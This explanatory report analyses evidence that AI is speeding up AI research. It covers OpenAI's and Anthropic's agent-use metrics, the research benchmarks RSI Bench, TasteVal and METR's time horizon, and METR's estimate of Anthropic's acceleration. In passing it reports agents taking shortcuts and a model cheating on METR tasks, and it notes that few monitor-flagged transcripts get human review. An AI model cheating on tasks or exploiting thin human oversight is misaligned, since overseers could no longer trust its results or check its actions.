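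Giansiracusa is right about the code, and Anthropic largely concedes this in its own caveats. Anthropic also has a commercial motive, but that motive doesn't always favour high figures. A high figure for uplift may impress investors, while a low figure for overall progress spares the company from declaring that a model has crossed one of its warning thresholds. Anthropic has published both for the same model, the high figure from its staff survey and the low one from its own estimate of how much that uplift speeds up progress. It also published the 20% result that undercuts its most striking claim about judgement, although it put that result in a footnote and the 64% result in a chart.

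Outsiders could settle more of these questions if they could see the data. Anthropic has since published more details of its survey method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Redwood Research wants a third party to interview employees and managers, using the same precisely worded questions at every company. Kwa wants developers to measure the value of their code as well as its length.

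## OpenAI's research figures and what other developers disclose

OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026, three months after Anthropic. They cover how much the company's researchers use coding agents, what they use them for and how often the agents succeed. In the same paper, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the "median researcher" in these figures may not be a scientist.

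### Tokens and agent hours

At the start of 2026, the median researcher by agent use used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

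Usage is very uneven. If everyone in the top tenth of staff uses at least $7,000 a day, they add at least $700 to the organisation's daily average per person, while the half who use agents least add at most about $300. The top tenth therefore account for more than twice as much usage as the bottom half, and rapid growth in the total may come mostly from a few heavy users.

OpenAI also adds up how long its agents run. Before June the total was below the hours that people worked. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misread it as more than three days of "research output" per human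 day. Since 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, an organisation could reach roughly that ratio by running one agent per person 24 hours a day.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the ratio of agent hours to human hours at 5.7 by November. The ratio at least tripled between the end of May and mid-August, then grew about 1.8-fold over the next three months.

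Spending and running time are inputs, and either could rise without faster progress. Spending goes up when staff switch to a more expensive model. An agent that retries a bad fix for six hours adds as much running time as one that takes six hours to find the right fix, and a better model that needs only one hour adds less. OpenAI also reports that more researchers now have four or more agents running at once. That count includes subagents, which other agents start, so a software update that made agents delegate more would raise the number even if nobody worked differently.

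### Code and experiments

OpenAI's researchers are also contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research than token spending, because an experiment tests something. But OpenAI notes that its compute has grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments even without agents. The count also gives a quick test the same weight as a large training run. The August record came while OpenAI was restricting reinforcement learning on its newest models for safety and security reasons, so the count can rise even when some of the most important training slows down.

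OpenAI describes the goal of much of this work as getting an improvement into one of its core models. Researchers have to design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and add the idea to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Suppose a team gets four improvements into the core model each quarter because the schedule has room for only four large confirmation runs. If agents tripled the number of small experiments, the team would produce more code and use more tokens and agent hours, but the model would still get four improvements. They might be better, since the team would have more candidates to choose from. Measuring results would mean counting the improvements that reach the core model and estimating how much each one helps, preferably with compute held fixed.

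OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) groups the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. It lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, alongside an index of model capability. Researchers do produce code and experiments, but they use them as inputs to build better models. Only the capability index measures the models themselves, and it would also rise if OpenAI simply trained on more chips.

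### What the agents work on

OpenAI sorted agents' tokens by the six phases of research in Epoch AI's list, which starts with deciding and ends with communicating, to see which parts of research the agents do. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, technical help and the monitoring of training runs notably so, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens.

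This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But an agent's two-sentence recommendation to drop a project may affect the research more than 5,000 lines of code. To show who decides, OpenAI would have to track how often researchers follow such recommendations.

The evidence about technical support is less ambiguous. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that picked up the questions. This evidence doesn't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, and those who still needed a colleague's help would presumably have kept asking. So agents have taken over real support work and freed up the people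 who used to answer questions. How much this speeds up research depends on how long those questions used to delay experiments.

### How often agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. Agents still needed a lot of steering on longer tasks, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

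By November, agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen adds that they did so without human help and that performance varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but completed only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). A researcher can take over a failed step, but the project then has to wait for the researcher.

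Success rates are a better measure of what AI contributes than agent hours, but they depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rates will understate the improvement. OpenAI also excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these probably include many of the open-ended ones. A fixed set of tasks avoids the problem of changing difficulty. OpenAI has one for debugging research, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of its problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

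### The research intern and the 2028 target

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. The claim is plausible by that definition, but the definition sets no success rate and doesn't rule out human intervention. An agent that completed some multi-day tasks with help would qualify even if it failed at most of them. The 46% figure from two months later, though for much shorter tasks, better indicates how far researchers can rely on agents working alone.

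OpenAI's next target is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a 2025 livestream, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). Kahn explains that this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Moving from intern to researcher therefore largely requires "decide" work, which agents do least, according to OpenAI's token figures. OpenAI writes that it is making strong progress, but success on well-defined tasks is weak evidence for that because someone else has already chosen the question.

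Meeting the target would still fall short of full RSI, because OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's post as evidence that frontier companies expect to have no human left in the loop by 2027 or 2028, but that goes further than OpenAI's stated aim.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

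Anthropic published more figures in mid-September and encouraged its competitors to share similar ones, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues, who collect many of the recent numbers, complain that companies disclose them voluntarily and sporadically, and that each company uses its own metrics. The table shows that few of the figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish can be compared directly.

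| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of agent work | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday (November) | About 30,000 agents at any one time (August) | Only with staff numbers and the same rule for idle agents |
| Task success | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, unaided (November) | 76% of the most open-ended tasks, without correction (May) | No, because one sorts tasks by length and the other by openness |
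| Autonomy | Planning is a minimal share of agent tokens (August) | Claude leads 26% of research and development work (August) | No, because one measures volume of text and the other share of work |
| Human review | 0.001% to 0.01% of coding sessions escalated | About 50 transcripts read per week | Roughly |

Thirty thousand agents running all day would add up to 90,000 eight-hour workdays. Dividing that by Anthropic's research and engineering headcount would give a ratio that could be compared with OpenAI's, but only if both companies counted idle time the same way. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and counting that time could make the ratio five times as large.

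Success rates depend just as much on the counting rule. Suppose agents complete 60 out of 100 long tasks, and a person steps in on 35 of those 60. OpenAI's September measure includes tasks completed with interventions, so the success rate would be 60%. Anthropic counts a success only if the session needed no correction, so its rate would be 25% if all 35 interventions were corrections.

The two companies' measures of autonomy are more comparable. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's categories of research work, and Anthropic uses a scale that matches Epoch AI's levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Work that Claude "leads" corresponds to level 4, and its share was under 1% in February. If both companies published the category and the level, outsiders could compare, for example, how much of the "decide" work AI leads at each company.

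Pistillo and colleagues read too much into the 26% when they treat it as a sign that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. Claude could lead the building of an evaluation without having any say in whether a model ships, and according to the same report, people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's charts show research getting closer to full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in the same story that years of attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements, not big creative leaps. The 26% figure can't settle this because it measures how much of the work Claude does, not how original the results are.

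Almost none of the agents' activity at Anthropic or OpenAI gets a separate human check. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions. Reading a transcript and escalating a session are different events, so the rates can't be used to rank the companies, but human checks are rare at both under any reasonable definitions.

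### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind has disclosed that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a measured effect on model training that neither OpenAI's agent hours nor Anthropic's line counts provide. Google also reports whether its newer models have reached its warning thresholds. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. A yes-or-no answer like this can't show how quickly a company is approaching a threshold.

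In March, Elon Musk said that in improving xAI's Grok models, "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", ABC News reported. That could describe a company where AI leads 5% of the research or one where it leads 50%. Outside accounts are scarce. In October, Perrigo (2026) described one in TIME, in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, as a rare look at how companies are trying to build self-improving AI.

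Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to write a minimum standard for disclosure, starting with how much review and decision-making companies have handed to AI. This would help governments see who is in charge of the research. To judge whether the research is speeding up, governments would also need a common measure of results, such as how much compute each company needs each year to reach the same score on a fixed test.

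## Tests of whether AI agents can do AI research

Outside researchers have built several tests of how well AI agents do AI research. Every model gets the same tasks, which isn't true of the success rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The results are still hard to reconcile. Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than expert researchers on one test, but on another it closes about a quarter of the gap between a working solution and a perfect one.

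### Improving on a baseline

Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, released RSI Bench on 2 December 2026. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. The tasks span ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing network architectures and making trained models cheaper to run.

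An agent starts each task with code, data and a solution that already works. It can edit, train and measure as often as it likes within a budget of at most 12 H100-hours (one H100-hour is an hour on one of Nvidia's H100 chips). Scale AI then scores the submission on a hidden test, by how much of the gap between the starting solution and the best possible score the agent has closed. On one task, the starting solution solves 11% of problems. An agent that gets to 74% has closed

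$$\frac{74-11}{100-11} = \frac{63}{89} \approx 71\%$$

of the gap. A submission that makes things worse gets a negative score, down to −100, so one disastrous attempt can cancel two good ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 13 models that Scale AI tested, closes 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closes 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averages more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

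A perfect score is a poor upper limit for many of these tasks. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the theoretical best isn't always achievable, and give no score for human researchers. If the best achievable score on the example task were 80%, the same agent would have closed 91% of the gap (63 of 69 points).

The distortion could be much larger in pre-training. Developers usually judge a pre-trained model by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The theoretical minimum is zero, but no model can reach it because human writing isn't fully predictable. Suppose the starting solution has a loss of 3.0 and the best researchers could reduce it to 2.7 within the budget. An agent that reaches 2.82 has closed 6% of the gap to zero, but 60% of the gap to the best researchers' loss. So if Scale AI scores its pre-training tasks this way, 6.2% could mean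 that agents are very bad at pre-training research or that they are fairly good at it. A few human attempts at each task would help a lot in determining which is true.

Selecting for hard tasks also lowers the scores. Before a task enters the benchmark, four frontier agents try it, and two Scale AI researchers check that it is still hard for frontier models. This makes sense for a test meant to last, but it makes the average score a poor guide to the share of AI research that agents can do.

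Comparisons between models are more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the two within about a month of each other. According to Yi and Gosai, agents fail by stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts. A bigger budget wouldn't help an agent that stops before using up its current one.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research taste includes knowing which ideas are worth testing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure it separately from coding by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whether the Researcher is GPT-4, Opus 5.5 or a person, so a better result has to come from choosing better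 experiments or drawing better conclusions from them.

The test has eight open-ended tasks, on subjects such as curating pre-training data and fine-tuning models, and each run gets up to 40 hours of chip time. Efficiency compares the chip time needed to reach the same score, so a model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour score is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, matching the 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The time it spends thinking between experiments doesn't count against the limit, which seems reasonable because chips for experiments may well be what limits an automated research workforce.

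The human comparison is unusually good. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. With 24 people and eight tasks, each baseline is the best of only about three experts, but Opus 5.5's figure is an average over several runs, so the comparison still favours the humans.

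The 95% interval around 2.3 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and results vary greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn put more trust in the trend. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores have not accelerated, doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

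Both trends can be right if scores rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model whose scores are about 5% higher throughout will reach 100 after 20 hours, so a 5% better result counts as twice the efficiency. Efficiency is the better measure of how much can be done with a fixed stock of chips, but the final score, which is improving much more slowly, better reflects how good the resulting models are.

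TasteVal also gives the Researcher a quick and trustworthy score after every experiment, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had kept their scores.

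The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this check matters little on TasteVal because the scoring is nearly free of noise, but at a frontier developer a lucky result could end up in a very expensive training run.

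Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions, and none had a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The experts' submissions also contained nothing new by this standard, so the finding isn't good evidence for Lambert's view that AI can automate only narrow research. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

TasteVal begins after somebody has chosen the problem, and models do worse on tests of choosing one. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could still be right. Hall and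 Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measurement of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve, which can be written as

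$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\gamma}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\gamma$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is 50%. If $\gamma$ were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. Agents usually finish much faster than people do on the tasks they complete.

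*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, and the two publications were 20 months apart, which also gives 3.6 months per doubling, although the sets of tasks were different.

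METR has had trouble keeping up with this growth. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs many tasks that the model fails. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With few hard tasks left, small decisions in the analysis affect the results more. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. Estimates can also depend heavily on how METR counts runs in which the model cheats, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

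Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes three working weeks in total, and some of them may not finish. METR's November update includes tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the earlier set. Estimating takes less work than timing people, but it is a weaker basis for a claim about weeks of work.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, accounts for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times were all off by about as much as one person's speed differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The speed of improvement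 is therefore much better established than the claim that agents can do a week's work.

### Work without a scoring script

Programs can check success on most of METR's time-horizon tasks, but these checks can miss many flaws. A study in METR's *Notes* looked at code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

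METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and the results were much worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

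Experts will have to keep supplying the next model's training signal until agents can design evaluations that specialists would want to use.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own research, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to decide when its work is finished. Epoch AI's October report, *Can AI automate Epoch?*, had already found that frontier models handle well-defined tasks reliably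 but fail in more open-ended work.

The employee standard is a pass mark, and an agent can be very useful without reaching it. A draft that is 82% of the way to that standard could save a researcher days, or it could take nearly as long to repair as to write, depending on how easy the remaining problems are to spot. Epoch AI's staff don't train frontier models, so their tasks test analysis and judgement, which AI developers also need, but don't measure whether an agent could improve a training run.

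### Different tasks and different people

Much of the difference between these tests' results comes from how clearly each test defines success. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.2 on RSI Bench, where an agent can check its progress with a script, but 17 points behind on Epoch AI's work, where a person has to read the result. Reinforcement learning works best on problems that a program can check, which helps explain why models have improved fastest on them.

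Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do all eight tasks alone, writing and running its own code. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the expert's, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. This is some evidence that models can complete small projects as well as choose good experiments, so an inability to complete projects may not explain the difference between TasteVal and Epoch AI's trial. But these projects had one goal, one chip and no colleagues. An engineer at a frontier developer may have to fit a change into a system that hundreds of people are modifying, and neither TasteVal nor RSI Bench tests anything like that.

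METR and Epoch AI also compare models with different kinds of workers. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the code, and warns that an employee who knew the project would probably be faster. A task that METR counts as a week might take such an employee a few days. Epoch AI's standard comes from people who do this work every day and know what their colleagues want. A model could therefore beat METR's contractors but fall short of Epoch AI's staff on the same task.

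Opus 5.5's results are especially hard to interpret because RSI Bench has no human comparison. Opus 5.5 scores 25 to 26% on RSI Bench but beats strong experts on TasteVal. The two benchmarks cover similar kinds of work, so those experts might not score much above 25% on RSI Bench either. If so, agents may already be as good as experts at short, well-defined research problems, and their low scores may mostly reflect how far experts themselves are from a perfect score. The published results are also consistent with experts scoring 60%, in which case Yi and Gosai are right that today's agents fall well short.

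### From skill to a loop

All of these tests measure skill, the lowest rung on the ladder of evidence, so high scores wouldn't prove that a self-improvement loop exists. Yi and Gosai assume that agents need to be proficient at tasks like theirs before recursive self-improvement is possible. That is plausible for full RSI, but a loop that still includes people needs much less. Agents that are useless at pre-training could still speed up post-training, so low scores don't rule out a loop.

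Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort (unless a shortage of compute for experiments prevents it), and more effort produces more capable models. The tests above mostly concern the first link. TasteVal is also relevant to the second, since an agent that needs less chip time per result can produce more results with the same chips. None of the tests covers the third, because nobody uses the agents' submissions to train a better agent.

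The most direct test of the first link is METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and spent eight hours making a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Comparing two models also avoids the problem that spoiled METR's earlier trial, in which developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If METR repeated the study with each new model, it could track how much research labour each generation adds. The pilot covers only one task, though, and that task again has a very clear score.

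Even a large and reliable uplift would not be enough to sustain faster progress. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. A test at a single point in time can't measure that growth, so some forecasters use a model instead. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress, the probability that better taste alone could sustain an accelerating loop rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on eight tasks with one chip each, and whether it does is the most important open question.

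A real test of the loop would have to train a new agent using an earlier agent's improvements, then measure how well the new agent does AI research. Suppose agent A gets a fixed amount of compute to improve the recipe that produced it, and its changes make the recipe 20% more efficient. The experimenters train agent B with the new recipe on the same number of chips. Then A and B each try to improve the new recipe further, with equal budgets and no human help. If A gains another 8% and B gains 12%, A's work has produced a better researcher, which would be evidence of a loop. But B's 12% is less than the 20% gained in the first round, so the loop would be slowing. For it to accelerate, B would have to gain more than 20% despite starting from a recipe with fewer easy improvements left, and B's successor would have to gain even more.

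Running this test at full scale would mean training several frontier models just for the experiment, which only a few companies could afford. A cheaper version could start from a model with public weights and let it improve only its own post-training. This version would leave out pre-training, but outsiders could run it while holding the chips and human help constant.

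## METR's independent estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing

Measuring whether a whole company is speeding up requires comparing its successive models and what went into them, which METR did at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest outside look so far at whether AI is speeding up a developer's progress. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade.

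### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of what it reviewed, which also includes metrics from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

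Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR was therefore mostly analysing numbers that Anthropic had produced. It could compare them with one another and with what employees said, but that wouldn't necessarily expose a mistake in how Anthropic had run a benchmark.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. A bigger problem is that METR needs Anthropic's permission for future access, and METR acknowledges that it could lose such access by criticising a company's redactions.

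Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's warning threshold is near that number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

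### How many benchmarks become one score

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, and at either end a better model hardly changes the score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of that index.

An index of this kind gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

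$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

The analyst takes a table of scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce it. Doing well on benchmarks where other models score poorly raises a model's estimated capability. The analyst can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 180 should score 98%. Going from 160 to 180 therefore adds only ten percentage points to the score, so a few faulty questions could badly distort the capability estimate. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the capability of its newest models the hardest to estimate.

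The next step is to plot capability against time and fit one straight line up to October 2025 and another after it. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first, so if Anthropic's best score had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. Because the scale is constructed, this would not necessarily mean that the models were becoming more useful, or getting closer to doing research on their own, 1.9 times as fast.

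### The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9

METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval shows how uncertain the ratio is under one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement also draws on other evidence, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

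Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding internal models makes that reading much harder to defend, and including the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. Using them is right in principle, since unreleased models are also part of a company's progress, but all models need to be dated the same way. If an analyst dated older models by their public release and newer ones by the day employees first used them, the newest points would move earlier by weeks or months, and the line would look steeper than it should.

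When METR ran the analysis with models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how fast it was improving. In the example above, if the old rate had been 13.6 points a year instead of 10, a year with 19 points would be an acceleration of 1.4. METR's other explanation is that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would distort the 1.4 and make 1.9 the better estimate for Anthropic.

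These explanations have opposite implications, and the published figures don't show which is right. Tests that no company has seen before would help. If Anthropic's older models did better on them than other companies' models of the same age with similar benchmark scores, that would support METR's second explanation.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Training compute can explain the steeper line only if its growth sped up. If compute tripled every year throughout the period, it would raise scores by about the same amount each year, and the line would stay straight.

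METR saw Anthropic's internal compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is probably METR's most valuable finding about the cause, since outsiders could only have guessed. It was natural to suspect compute because Anthropic's revenue has been growing so quickly, and more revenue means more money for compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that this revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI.

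Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration has several possible causes. More chips for experiments could help researchers find improvements faster, as could more staff, better data or a new training method that happened to work well. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a considerable part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain.

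The 80% refers to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and AI's part of that is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72.$$

With AI's contribution but none of the other new factors, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as before. Multiplying the factors' effects instead of adding them gives nearly the same answer ($1.9^{0.8} \approx 1.67$). If AI accounted for just over half of the extra speed, the figure would be about 1.5. If the true overall acceleration is 1.4 times, AI's 80% share of the extra speed would make progress about 1.3 times as fast as before.

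METR's reasoning for the 80% figure is not public. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The public version contains only an argument by elimination and evidence that employees use AI heavily. Heavy use shows that AI could be the cause, but employees would use AI about as much if it were contributing 30%.

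The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes the best case for another cause in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have sped up because it got large-scale reasoning training to work, a year after OpenAI did. This training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, and almost all of that speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar doubling in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not good enough in 2024.

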